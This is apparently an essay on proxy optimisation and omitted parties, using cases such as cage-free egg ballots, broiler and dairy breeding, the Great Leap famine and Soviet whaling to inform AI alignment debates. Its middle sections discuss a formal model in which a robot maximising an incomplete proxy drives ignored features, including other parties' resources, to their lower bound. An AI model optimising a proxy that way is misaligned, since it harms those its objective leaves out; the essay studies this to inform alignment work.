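In 2008, 63.5 percent of California voters approved Proposition 2, which banned small cages for laying hens. In *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk estimates that 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians were buying at the time came from hens in such cages.

Ten years later, 62.7 percent of voters approved Proposition 12, which required eggs sold in the state to come from cage-free hens from 2022. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, reports that 70 percent of eggs sold in California at the time came from caged hens. Only 25 percent of consumers bought cage-free eggs, which cost about a dollar more per dozen.

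Economists call this the *vote-buy gap*. It might be an illusion, since vegans can vote against cages without ever buying eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, checked this by observing the same people shopping and voting, with real food and real money:

1. Participants chose between an expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional eggs, a snack with no animal products, and nothing.
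2. In groups of about five or fifty, they voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group.
3. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left.

In the control condition, about 80 percent of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs then voted to ban it, so the gap between people's choices and their votes is real, at least for cookies.

Woolley's explanation is that a purchase and a vote have different effects. He estimates that the median shopper would pay only 11 cents more for a dozen cage-free eggs, but the average markup was $1.06. A shopper who bought them anyway would be 95 cents worse off and would change almost nothing for hens in general. If the law makes everyone buy them, that shopper loses about the same amount, but all the hens that supply California leave their cages, so it is consistent to buy caged eggs and vote to ban them.

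Woolley compared votes on Proposition 12 in 19,061 precincts with what the law would cost local buyers of conventional eggs. He estimates that the median voter valued the law at about $20 a year. Only $2.60 of this was for the eggs themselves, and about $17 was for the improvement in hens' lives.

His method treats any value people show in their votes but not in their purchases as this collective benefit, so it would also count people who simply enjoyed casting a kind vote. But after he corrected for a possible correlation between egg prices and concern for hens, voters who faced higher costs were less likely to vote yes, which suggests they took the cost seriously.

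The cookie experiment is evidence against Woolley's explanation. If people vote for a ban because it does more good than one purchase, the vote-buy gap should be larger in groups of fifty than in groups of five, but Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that it was smaller. This is not a strong test, because fifty people's cookies affect the world's hens little more than five people's do. Woolley's explanation still seems the most plausible, but it is far from proven.

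If he is right, people kept buying caged eggs because no single shopper could do much about the cages. Plenty of people knew about them, and most voters rejected them when they could act together. On his account, caged eggs were neither a specification error nor a knowing trade-off by the public, so such a case supports conclusion A but not B.

Sometimes a group has no clear preference at all. Korinek and Balwit cite a problem that Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose three people rank chickens by how fast they grow:

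| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Fast | Medium | Slow |
| Ben | Medium | Slow | Fast |
| Cara | Slow | Fast | Medium |

Two of the three prefer fast to medium, two prefer medium to slow, and two prefer slow to fast. These majority preferences form a cycle, so we can't use majority voting to decide whether the industry's objective matches what the group wants. California's voters avoided this problem because each ballot had only two options.

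### Hidden harms and late discoveries

Some people may also know about a harm and hide it from those who could stop it. The Soviet fisheries ministry knowingly made a trade-off, but the International Whaling Commission had only false reports. For the commission, the illegal hunt was an execution gap, because the whalers broke its rules. The Chinese leaders were also misled by false reports, but they have less of an excuse because they had made honest reporting dangerous.

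Shoppers may be ignorant in a milder way, wrongly believing that their eggs are already cage-free. Paul and colleagues tested this by telling some participants clearly which eggs were in each snack. Lusk says the results slightly supported this explanation. But even with clear information, the share of participants who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks that contained cage-free eggs. The thesis version, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reports no strong support for any explanation. Ignorance probably explains some of the gap in real shops, but not most of it.

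Those in charge may also find out about the harm only when the process has become expensive to leave. Many food companies have signed the European Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for broilers drawn up by animal welfare organisations. According to Zootecnica International's *Costs and Implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU*, meeting the standards would raise production costs by 37.5 percent per kilogram, and farmers would need 9,692 new poultry houses, at a total of €8.24 billion, to keep producing as much meat.

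These trade-press figures may be somewhat high, and they are for a switch by the whole EU. The one-off building cost is roughly €18 per EU resident, so the permanent increase in production costs is probably the bigger obstacle. Dutch supermarkets changed the chicken they sell within a few years, which suggests that switching is expensive but possible, at least in a rich country.

A principal that keeps an objective because changing it would be too disruptive is still making a knowing trade-off. But it might never have chosen that objective if it had known at the start what would happen. In that case, the harm began as a specification error and continued because changing the objective was so disruptive. This is plausible for the German foresters, who had already planted whole forests of spruce by the time the second crop did poorly. It doesn't excuse the Chinese government, which could have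 stopped exporting grain in 1960 without rebuilding anything.

### Do purchases show what people want?

Defenders of the objection reply that people buy cheap chicken every week, often with a more expensive kind on the same shelf, and that most governments that could ban fast-growing breeds don't. On this view, the industry's principals are its customers, and its objective serves them as intended. MichaelStJules made a similar argument about voters in his reply to Benquo.

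The egg ballots weaken this argument, because they show that purchases can understate what people would choose together. Bos and colleagues also cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who thinks it is a category mistake to use cost-benefit economics to assess people's values on public questions. On his view, someone can want one thing as a consumer and another as a citizen, and these wants differ in kind, not just in amount.

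But the ballots were about cages for laying hens, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about the growth of meat chickens. Over a third of voters opposed each measure, and $20 a year is not a large sum. Some supporters may also have valued the ban less than its cost. In the cookie experiment, between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it. Lusk reports that egg producers worry about this, because they have to pay for the change and may then lose sales. So the claim that the industry gives most people roughly what they want may well be true for meat chickens.

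If the harm was knowingly accepted, that only rules out a specification gap. Giving the customers what they wanted didn't make the birds any better off. The argument doesn't work at all for the Chinese peasants, who had no say in how much grain the state took from them.

### Which cases are evidence of what

The rat farms in Hanoi and the crops lost after the sparrow campaign remain good evidence of specification error. In both cases the government lost something it wanted and changed course after finding out. The poor second crops of spruce are also good evidence, at least for the period before critics publicised the risk in 1886. The falling fertility of American dairy cows can be included more tentatively, since breeders did eventually select for fertility but were slow to start.

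Other cases are mainly evidence about whom an objective serves. These include the hunger of broiler chickens' parents, the German villagers' loss of their forests, the Soviet ministry's destruction of whale stocks, and the Chinese famine after Lushan. Anyone who worries that AI systems will faithfully serve their owners at other people's expense can reasonably cite these cases, but they are poor evidence that AI developers will overlook something.

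Lame broilers are the hardest case to classify. Breeders at first failed to foresee the scale of the lameness, which gives conclusion B some support. But once they saw it, most of them left the problem largely uncorrected, whereas a principal would correct a specification error. Had they known in 1957, before the whole industry depended on fast growth, they might have acted differently, or they might have made the same choice earlier.

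## Does optimisation leave out those who have no say?

Chickens had no say in what breeders selected for, and Chinese villagers had almost none in how much grain they owed. Based on these cases, the reply to the deliberate-choice objection is that hard optimisation harms people and animals who can't influence the objective, whether somebody forgot them or decided to ignore them.

An *omitted party* is a person, group or animal that a process affects but whose interests carry no weight in the objective. A party has *representation* if its interests count in the objective, either because it has the power to object or because somebody with power acts on its behalf. If the reply is right, groups without representation should fare worse than groups with it, and there should be some general reason why.

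### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a general reason. In their model, a human gives a robot an objective and lets it change the world:

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the human values. More of any feature is better.
- Every increase in a feature costs something, and the total cost can't exceed a fixed limit.
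- Each feature has a lower bound, which is the worst value it can take.
- The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores the rest.

They prove that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every feature the proxy ignores is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some ignored feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged but reduces the cost, which frees resources for a feature the proxy counts. Spending them there raises the proxy, so it wasn't at its maximum. The proxy can therefore be at its maximum only if every ignored feature is at its lower bound.

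The proof does not require the robot to be hostile. Suppose two parties share 10 units of some resource, so *x* + *y* ≤ 10, and neither can have less than zero. Each party's welfare is the square root of what it has, so an extra unit helps a party less the more it already has. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, but the proxy is √*x* alone. Both parties start with 2 units.

| | First party (*x*) | Second party (*y*) | True value |
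|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| No spare resources left | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| One unit taken from the second party | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Until the first party has 8 units, the robot can use unclaimed resources, and the second party loses nothing. After that, every unit comes from the second party, which ends with nothing. The true value falls from 4.24 to 3.16 during this second stage but stays above the initial 2.83, so anyone comparing only the values at the start and end would call the result an improvement.

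If both parties had started with 4 units, the total would have fallen from 4 to 3.16. The break-even point is 2.5 units each, so the same proxy does more damage to the total if the omitted party started out reasonably well off.

The proof uses only the proxy, the cost and the lower bounds, not the true value, so the second party ends with nothing whether or not the human would care. The model is therefore relevant to cases in which people knowingly accepted the harm.

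The theorem depends heavily on the shared budget. It assumes that anything the omitted party has could be taken and used to increase the proxy. Resource allocation theory makes a similar assumption about animals' bodies, but that assumption held only partly, since selection for milk left some traits that breeders ignored unharmed.

### How bad the total gets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the human ends up worse off overall, which requires a further condition. The set of feasible states that are at least as good as some chosen level must be *compact*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that if this condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes the true value below any given level, as long as some ignored feature can fall far enough.

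The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. In his example the true value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising *x* alone leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is (3, 3) but rises from 4 to 4.25 if the start is (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether maximising the proxy will leave the human worse off. It guarantees harm only if ignored features can fall very low, and here they can't fall below zero.

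The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling the same values to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The condition no longer holds, but maximising *x* still leads to the same corner.

He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every state that is the best the human can afford, at least one ignored feature is above its lower bound.
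- *Actual Balance:* some ignored feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every affordable state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy never produces the best state. Under Actual Balance, it eventually leaves the human worse off than doing nothing would. In the square-root example, Minimal Balance holds because the best division is 5 units each. Actual Balance holds if the parties start with 4 units each, but not if they start with 2 each.

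Neth's conditions also require less precise measures of value. Minimal Balance only requires people to agree on which states are best, and Actual Balance requires some ranking of better and worse. China in 1958 satisfies Actual Balance by almost anyone's ranking, because no amount of steel or exported grain would make up for having no living villagers. Whether broiler farming satisfies it depends on how much a chicken's welfare counts.

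Neth admits that all these results are about the long run. They don't describe how fast the process reaches its end or how much harm it does on the way. This limits how far historical cases can confirm them. Many British broilers walked badly, but most did not, and Soviet whalers stopped before they had killed every whale. We would see partial damage like this whether the process was heading for the lower bound or the damage was going to level off well short of it.

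### Absent from the bargain

Neth suggests thinking of the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The true value represents the best agreement among all of them, and the proxy the best agreement among only some. Ignored features are people whose concerns nobody represents. Minimal Balance then means that the best agreement among everyone would leave something for at least one of the unrepresented people.

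This seems plausible, and Neth points out that it fits formal theories of bargaining, which go back to the mathematician John Nash. Nash's solution is the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. In the square-root example, if each party would get nothing without an agreement, that product is √*x* × √*y*. It equals 5 when each has 5 units and 0 when one has all 10. The division that maximises the proxy is therefore the worst possible bargain by Nash's standard.

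But real bargainers get a share because they can refuse. A worker can leave and a farmer can withhold grain, but a chicken has no way to threaten anyone. If power decides the outcome, the chicken would get nothing even if it were included in the bargaining. Neth's version assumes an ideal agreement in which everybody's interests count, and a breeder who thinks that animals' interests hardly matter will reject that assumption. The model shows that those left out of the bargaining lose, but calling their loss a failure requires a moral argument that their interests should have counted.

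### Scott's four conditions

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, argues that the worst disasters of state planning happened when four things came together:

1. The state simplified nature and society so that officials could count and manage them.
2. Its leaders had an uncritical faith, which Scott calls *high modernism*, in the power of science and planning to redesign society.
3. The state was authoritarian enough to impose the plan by force.
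4. Civil society was too weak to resist.

Scott says a full-scale disaster needs all four. He regards simplification as an ordinary tool of government that also makes public health measures and relief for the poor possible. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he adds that a map can't transform a society by itself, because the power belongs to the people who use it. He also says there that working representative institutions have been by far the most important barrier to such schemes.

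The Great Leap Forward fits all four of Scott's conditions. Broiler farming doesn't. The birds couldn't resist, but the industry developed in democracies and needed no faith in a new society. Scott is explaining disasters caused by states, so this isn't a counterexample. He thinks large companies simplify the world just as much, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". That restraint would help those left out only if their suffering cost the company money.

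The evidence for the four conditions is weaker than the book's reputation suggests. Scott started with disasters and looked for what they had in common. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares this to listing four elements of the worst wildfires. Such a list can't show which elements matter unless you also look at forests that had most of them and didn't burn. Scott had written about one promising comparison, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge programme of dams and regional development under an elected American government, but he cut it to shorten the book.

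### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen writes in *Insurance Against Famine* (1998) that no substantial famine has ever happened in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. Famines have happened in ancient kingdoms, modern dictatorships, one-party states and colonies.

According to Sen, rulers don't go hungry themselves, so they may not hear about a famine unless journalists can report it, and they may not act unless they could lose an election over it. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government seriously tries, and that a government facing elections and public criticism has to try.

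India is his main example. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, four years before independence. It was India's last substantial famine, according to a book extract in ThePrint. Comparing India before and after independence is better than comparing it with China, because more stays the same. But independence changed more than who could vote, and India later received large shipments of American grain and adopted higher-yielding crops.

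Critics have found several possible exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, examines the Indian state of Bihar, which had a famine in 1966 and 1967 despite elections and a free press, though historians dispute how many people died. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes Malawi as having competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food supplies. He blames the famine mainly on worsening relations with foreign donors when the country's weak government especially needed their help. His book *Democracy and Famine* also covers Niger's famine of 2005.

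These cases refute the "ever" in Sen's claim unless his defenders can show that the famines were too small or the countries not democratic enough. That defence is risky because the definitions of "famine" and "democracy" can both be stretched. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counts Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a democracy for the purposes of the theory, since the country's newspapers would have reported a famine and Mugabe needed popular support to stay in power.

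A rough comparison suggests a weaker version of Sen's claim, that elections and newspapers prevent the worst famines but not every famine. Estimates of deaths in Malawi run from several hundred to a few thousand, in a population of over 11 million. Even if 3,000 people died there, China lost nearly a hundred times as large a share of its population in the Great Leap famine, going by the lowest estimate.

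They may also protect a large group better than a small one. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that a government that wants to keep its political support may rationally let people starve, because those who aren't hungry pay for relief through higher taxes or food prices.

Suppose that in a country of 100 voters, providing relief wins a government the vote of everyone who is hungry and loses it the votes of a tenth of everyone else. If 20 people are hungry, the government gains 20 votes and loses 8. If only 5 are hungry, it gains 5 and loses 9 or 10, so it keeps more votes by not providing relief. Although the hungry 5 can vote, they are nearly as exposed to neglect as people who can't.

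Ireland in the 1840s shows that having representatives may do little to protect a minority. Ireland sent more than 100 of the roughly 650 members of the Parliament in London, and newspapers reported the famine, but around a million people died. This supports the concern raised on Crooked Timber that an elected government can starve a group of citizens it doesn't care about. It doesn't refute Sen, because few Irish men could vote.

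Slow harms are another weak point, as Sen himself recognised. He and Jean Drèze estimated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that ordinary deprivation in India caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine did in total. The press rarely covers a death rate that stays too high for decades the way it covers a famine.

The Chinese villagers don't quite fit the model, because the plan did set aside food for them. But they had no safe way to tell Beijing that the forecast was wrong, and when Peng Dehuai did it for them, he lost his post. The famine is therefore better evidence that people without a say can't get a mistaken plan changed than that planners will give them no weight.

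Farrell and Fourcade (2023) write in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that people generally noticed the failures of high modernism, but officials largely ignored their complaints. They add that democracies were in theory more open to criticism, but often ignored it too, especially when it came from marginalised groups.

Farrell and Fourcade also explain why people need to know how an institution has classified them. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black ones, and anyone could see the pattern on a map. Lenders later moved to individual credit scores, which were less openly discriminatory but harder for people to challenge as a group.

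### Harms that cost the farmer

Farming is a different test because animals can't vote. If what happens to those left out depends on whether anyone with influence suffers with them, we would expect breeders to have dealt with the problems that cost farmers money and left the ones that hurt only the animals.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | How easy it is to measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
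| Broiler deaths | Bird and farmer | Easy | 9.7% in a 1991 strain, about 3% in recent Danish flocks of a fast-growing strain |
| Falling fertility in dairy cows | Farmer | Hard | American pregnancy rates have risen since 2000 |
| Moderate lameness shortly before slaughter | Bird | Fairly hard | About a quarter of British broilers walked badly in both 1992 and 2008 |
| Hunger of broilers' parents | Bird | Easy | In 2014 birds were still getting about a third of what they would eat by choice |

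We would expect this pattern if it matters who bears the loss. But the figures for deaths and lameness come from studies that weren't designed to be compared, and four harms are too few to prove much.

The cost of a problem to farmers seems to affect whether breeders respond to it at all, and ease of measurement probably affects how soon they respond. Some problems could be neglected just because they are hard to measure, as pain is compared with deaths, but two cases count against this explanation. Farmers know exactly how much feed breeding birds get, because they set the ration, and the birds are still hungry. Breeders also eventually improved cows' fertility, even though this was difficult.

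Farmers still put up with some harms that cost them money, such as broiler deaths. But the cost of severe lameness may be why Aviagen began selecting for leg health.

### Who does the leaving out?

One objection to the whole argument is that people, rather than optimisation, leave others out when they set the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human picks which features the proxy will count, and the theorem only describes what happens afterwards. Scott makes the same point in his remark about maps. A breeding company that cared about chickens could have given leg health more weight in its objective, and the same selection methods would then have produced sounder birds.

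This is right about where the omission comes from, but it understates the optimiser's part in the harm, because ignoring somebody becomes much more dangerous as the means of pursuing the objective improve. In the square-root example, the objective ignores the second party. A weak optimiser that stopped at (8, 2) would do that party no harm, but a stronger one with the same objective would take everything the party had. Similarly, farmers of the early twentieth century may have cared no more about chickens' legs than modern ones do, but they had no way of producing a bird that outgrew its legs in six weeks.

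Optimisation may also affect who sets the objective. In Braganza's simulation, agents who care about the real goal lose ground to competitors who don't. In China, the pressure to meet the plan helped remove officials who spoke up for the villages. Neither case shows that this always happens, but setting an objective and pursuing it are less separate than the objection assumes.

If people cause the omission, they can also limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to do this. One is to forbid the robot from changing any feature the proxy ignores, much as a welfare law might set a minimum standard. In the example, this would hold the second party at 2 units, so the robot would stop at (8, 2), the best point on its path. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever currently matters most. They show that this can work if the robot doesn't waste resources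 and doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

Neth objects that both remedies require people to track features they could not measure in the first place. He suggests simply stopping when things get worse, but concedes that it can be hard to tell when that happens. Breeders can easily measure a hungry hen's ration, but an omitted party like the hen also needs someone with power to want the remedy.

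### When the objective needs the omitted party

A party left out of the objective may be safe if the proxy depends on its welfare. Scott describes how beekeepers once harvested honey by driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. Modern hives let the beekeeper see how much honey there is and leave enough for the colony to survive the winter. A beekeeper who cares only about honey still has a reason to keep the bees alive, and better measurement made it easier to do so.

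We can add such a dependence to the square-root example. Suppose the first party can use at most 4 units for each unit the second party keeps, perhaps because the second party does the work. The proxy then reaches its maximum at (8, 2), not (10, 0). The theorem doesn't apply here because taking resources from the second party no longer frees them for the first.

But the second party keeps only what the first needs it to have, which is 2 units instead of the 5 it would get in the best division. If a new machine lets the first party use 9 units for each unit the second keeps, the second party's share drops to 1. Artificial insemination was this kind of change for turkeys, because males no longer had to be healthy enough to mate.

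Timing also matters, because the omitted party is safe only if its suffering reduces the proxy soon enough for the people in charge to care. The Chinese state needed villagers to plant the next year's crop, and the Soviet whaling industry needed whales to catch in later years, but this gave the villagers and whales little protection. Grain deliveries came due every autumn and whalers had annual plans to fulfil, whereas the damage from losing workers or whales came later and partly fell on other people.

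### Protection through others

Some parties without a vote do fairly well because others speak for them. Young children have parents who can vote. California's hens had no say in Proposition 12, but voters approved it. In the Netherlands, Wakker Dier helped push fast-growing chickens out of supermarkets. These cases count against any claim that optimisation always ruins those who have no say of their own.

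How much this kind of protection is worth depends on how much the others care. Suppose the objective in the square-root example counts the second party's welfare at half the weight of the first's:

√*x* + ½√*y*

The maximum is then at (8, 2), so the second party gets a fifth of the resources with half the weight. With a tenth of the weight, it gets about 0.1 units, or 1 percent. Giving a party a little weight is better than giving it none, but strong optimisation may still leave it with very little.

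It also matters whether the people in charge can ignore the advocate. Biologists warned the Soviet fisheries ministry about the whales, but the ministry was free to ignore their warnings. Mikhail Sholokhov got some food for his district by writing to Stalin, who could have refused. By contrast, egg producers can't ignore California's voters, and Dutch supermarkets can't ignore their customers.

The advocates also need to know that there is something to object to. Most people can picture a hen in a cage, but shoppers never see the parents of the chickens they buy. The parents' hunger doesn't show in the meat, and it is probably much harder to build a campaign around than cages are.

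## Were the failures corrected, and by what?

American dairy breeders now select for fertility, the Chinese government stopped killing sparrows in 1960, and Soviet whaling of humpbacks has ended. Endings like these are the basis for the objection that people will correct AI too, because people tend to notice when a target goes wrong and change it.

Famous proxy failures are a biased sample, because a bad target rarely becomes famous if somebody fixes it within a month. But the sample is probably also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

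It also matters how a harm ended. A *correction* reduces the harm by changing the objective or the process. A harm can also end because the process collapses or runs out of victims, but that gives no reason to expect a recovery next time. People often use a *workaround*, which treats a symptom so that the process can continue. For example, farmers ration the feed of broilers' parents to limit obesity.

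### Fertility in dairy cows

The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) runs the official American evaluations of dairy cattle. According to its *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (2017), selection for milk yield accounts for around three quarters of the increase between 1960 and 2000 in the time Holsteins took to conceive.

According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, the national index focused on production until 1994, when it added udder health and the length of a cow's productive life. Fertile cows stay in the herd longer, so breeders began to select for fertility indirectly. A direct measure of fertility, the *daughter pregnancy rate*, followed in 2003. The decline in pregnancy rates slowed in the mid-1990s and began to reverse in the early 2000s.

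Judging by these dates, the new indexes probably don't explain all of the correction. A cow conceived in 1994 was born in 1995 and had her first calf in about 1997, so the 1994 index can't explain much of what happened in the mid-1990s. For the same reason, the 2003 measure affected hardly any milking cows before 2006.

Farmers had also changed how they inseminated their cows. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* attributes part of the recovery to programmes that synchronise cows' ovulation so that farmers can inseminate them at a set time. These programmes get cows pregnant sooner without making them genetically more fertile, so this part of the recovery was a workaround.

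UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* reports that genetic merit for fertility is improving slowly but steadily. DNA testing has helped by making predictions of fertility 47 to 52 percent more reliable than those based only on an animal's parents.

Poor fertility was losing farmers money, and breeders could change the index whenever they liked, but they still began selecting for fertility about 20 years after Norway. The indexes also value fertility only for the money it earns. According to CDCB's *Trait DPR* (2026), daughter pregnancy rate has 2.1 percent of the emphasis in Net Merit, the main American index, though some other traits in the index also reward fertility. It has 5.6 percent in the index for grazing herds, where calving in the right season matters more.

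### Leg health in broilers

*Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, by Kapell, Hill and colleagues, follows three Aviagen lines that contribute to the fast-growing Ross 308. A 1984 study of the same lines had predicted that selection for weight would, at best, leave leg defects as common as they were. Aviagen then selected harder against these defects. Trained staff examined every bird at five or six weeks and culled any with a deformed leg or crooked toes. From 1990 they also X-rayed the males they were considering as parents, to look for tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage disorder.

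Over 25 years, the share of birds with deformed long leg bones fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year, reaching 8.6 to 12.9 percent by 2007 to 2010, depending on the line. Crooked toes became rare. Over the same period, the birds' weight at selection rose by 34 to 39 grams a year, or about 900 grams in total.

Breeders could improve both traits because the genetic correlation between weight and skeletal defects was unfavourable but weak, between 0.09 and 0.25. For example, if 10 percent of all birds and 14 percent of the heaviest had bad legs, breeders could still choose from 86 of every 100 of the heaviest birds. Selecting for sound legs as well as weight makes progress on weight somewhat slower.

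This is the best evidence in farming that people can correct a harm without giving up the original target, but it has weaknesses. Five of the six authors worked for Aviagen. The study had no unselected line for comparison, and feed, lighting and bedding all changed over the period. The birds lived on special breeding farms in Scotland, in better conditions than many commercial flocks.

Most importantly, none of the traits breeders selected on was a score for how well a bird walked. About a quarter of broilers on commercial British farms walked badly in both 1992 and 2008, even though leg deformities were falling in the breeding lines. Lameness might have become much worse without the selection, since the birds kept getting heavier.

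*Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) similarly credits breeders with reducing leg problems, but reports that fast-growing broilers still have impaired walking. It adds that a breeder's decision takes about four years to affect commercial flocks.

The correction also began before the 1984 study. Aviagen's own history, *Decades of Breeding for Welfare and Sustainability* (2023), dates breeding against leg defects to the 1960s. If that is accurate, a quarter of British broilers were lame after about 30 years of partial correction.

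### Hens that killed each other

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. Breeding from the best individual layers can make this worse, because an aggressive hen may lay well at the expense of her cage mates. Egg producers lose money when hens die, and they usually worked around the problem by trimming the birds' beaks.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that tried changing what breeders select. Muir kept each cock's daughters together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family.

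| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Longer lives explain more than half of the extra eggs, because hens that survived 348 days at the old rate of 0.52 eggs a day would have laid about 181 eggs.

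Muir kept his unselected hens one to a cage, where 9.1 percent of them died. We don't know how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the later years, so better management may explain some of the fall in mortality from 68 percent to 9 percent, but it is unlikely to explain a fall that large on its own.

Once the whole cage shared a score, a hen that killed her neighbours lowered it, so the correction didn't require a welfare trait. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, commercial breeders now test family groups on farms with different kinds of housing, and survival responds to this more than egg production or temperament does.

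### The cages themselves

Muir's hens were better adapted to their cages but still lived in them. Producers had no financial reason to give hens more room, so that correction had to come from outside the industry.

Ruth Harrison's book and the Brambell report had described battery cages to the British public by 1965. The European Union adopted a ban on bare cages in 1999 and gave farmers until January 2012 to comply, 47 years after the Brambell report. The European Commission then started legal proceedings against 13 member states that missed the deadline. Governments had the power to act all along, but they did so only after decades of campaigning and after Switzerland had shown that a country could do without battery cages.

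The ban also left cages legal if they had a perch, a nest, some litter and at least 750 square centimetres for each hen, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. In 2021, after nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition, the Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose ending the use of these cages. It missed that deadline and was still consulting the public in late 2025. In December 2025, the British government announced that it wanted to end the use of these cages in England.

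Progress in the United States has come from state laws and from companies' promises, many due by 2025, to buy only cage-free eggs. Roughly two fifths of American hens were cage-free by then, up from about a tenth in the mid-2010s, but many companies missed their deadlines. When bird flu pushed up egg prices early in 2025, Nevada temporarily suspended its cage-free law.

Promises to switch to slower-growing chickens have gone less well outside the Netherlands. Companies that signed the European Chicken Commitment were supposed to meet it by 2026, but KFC announced in late 2024 that its British restaurants would not. Norway's poultry industry, however, has gone further than the commitment's other supporters and plans to stop using fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027.

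### The birds that are still hungry

Nobody has corrected the hunger of the broilers' parents. In 2003 Compassion in World Farming, a British campaign group, asked the High Court to declare the rationing of the birds' feed unlawful, but it lost there and again on appeal in 2004.

Breeders have a partial remedy. In some strains, the mothers carry a dwarfism gene, so they eat less and need milder rationing, but their chicks grow almost normally. Switching to slower-growing broilers would also help the parent birds, which are the hungriest in the industry, because the parents of slower-growing broilers have smaller appetites. The campaign for that switch was mostly about the broilers themselves.

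### How the planning failures ended

The sparrow campaign ended after about two years. In late 1959 the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent the leadership a report on the benefits and harms of sparrows. The zoologists' argument wasn't new, but this time Mao listened, and in March 1960 he ordered people to stop killing sparrows. This failure was easy to correct because the government had nothing to lose by ending the campaign.

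China's grain procurement took longer to change after the first warnings. Mao began a correction in April 1959 but reversed it at Lushan. In the summer of 1960 the grain reserves of Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai fell to a few days' supply. Mao received a full report on the deaths in Xinyang that autumn. In November the leadership issued emergency orders that gave villagers back their private plots and told officials to stop seizing village property.

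The state took about 67 million tons of grain in 1959 and 40 million in 1961. Some of this decline came from the collapse in the harvest, from about 170 million tons to 148 million. But the state's share also fell, from 40 percent to 27 percent. At the 1959 rate it would have taken about 58 million tons in 1961, so villages kept roughly 18 million tons more than they would have. The government also began importing grain and moved millions of city dwellers back to the countryside.

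Villagers had been starving for at least a year before the November orders. Empty granaries in the cities may have changed the leaders' minds more than the news from Xinyang did, because the leaders could not ignore hunger in Beijing, but this is hard to prove.

Soviet whaling is mostly a case of collapse. In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed putting neutral observers on whaling ships, but the International Whaling Commission's observer scheme did not begin until 1972. Illegal catches then fell sharply, though some continued until 1979. The observers were a real correction because they made catches much harder to misreport. But they arrived a decade after the Southern Hemisphere's humpback populations had crashed, when far fewer whales were left to protect.

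German foresters took about a century to turn seriously from spruce plantations to mixed forests. Karl Gayer argued for mixed forests in 1886, and some foresters tried them in the 1920s, but Germany planted spruce on a large scale again after the Second World War, when it needed timber quickly. State forests moved seriously towards mixed planting only from the 1980s and 1990s, after pollution and storms had damaged many spruce stands. The drought that began in 2018, and the bark beetles that followed it, then cleared about half a million hectares of forest, much of it spruce. Some of the correction therefore resulted from beetle damage, because foresters are replanting a good deal of the cleared land with mixed species.

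### Is correction quicker when the people in charge pay?

Together, these outcomes suggest the hypothesis that people correct a proxy failure quickly when it harms whoever set the objective, slowly when correction depends on outside advocates, and otherwise not at all.

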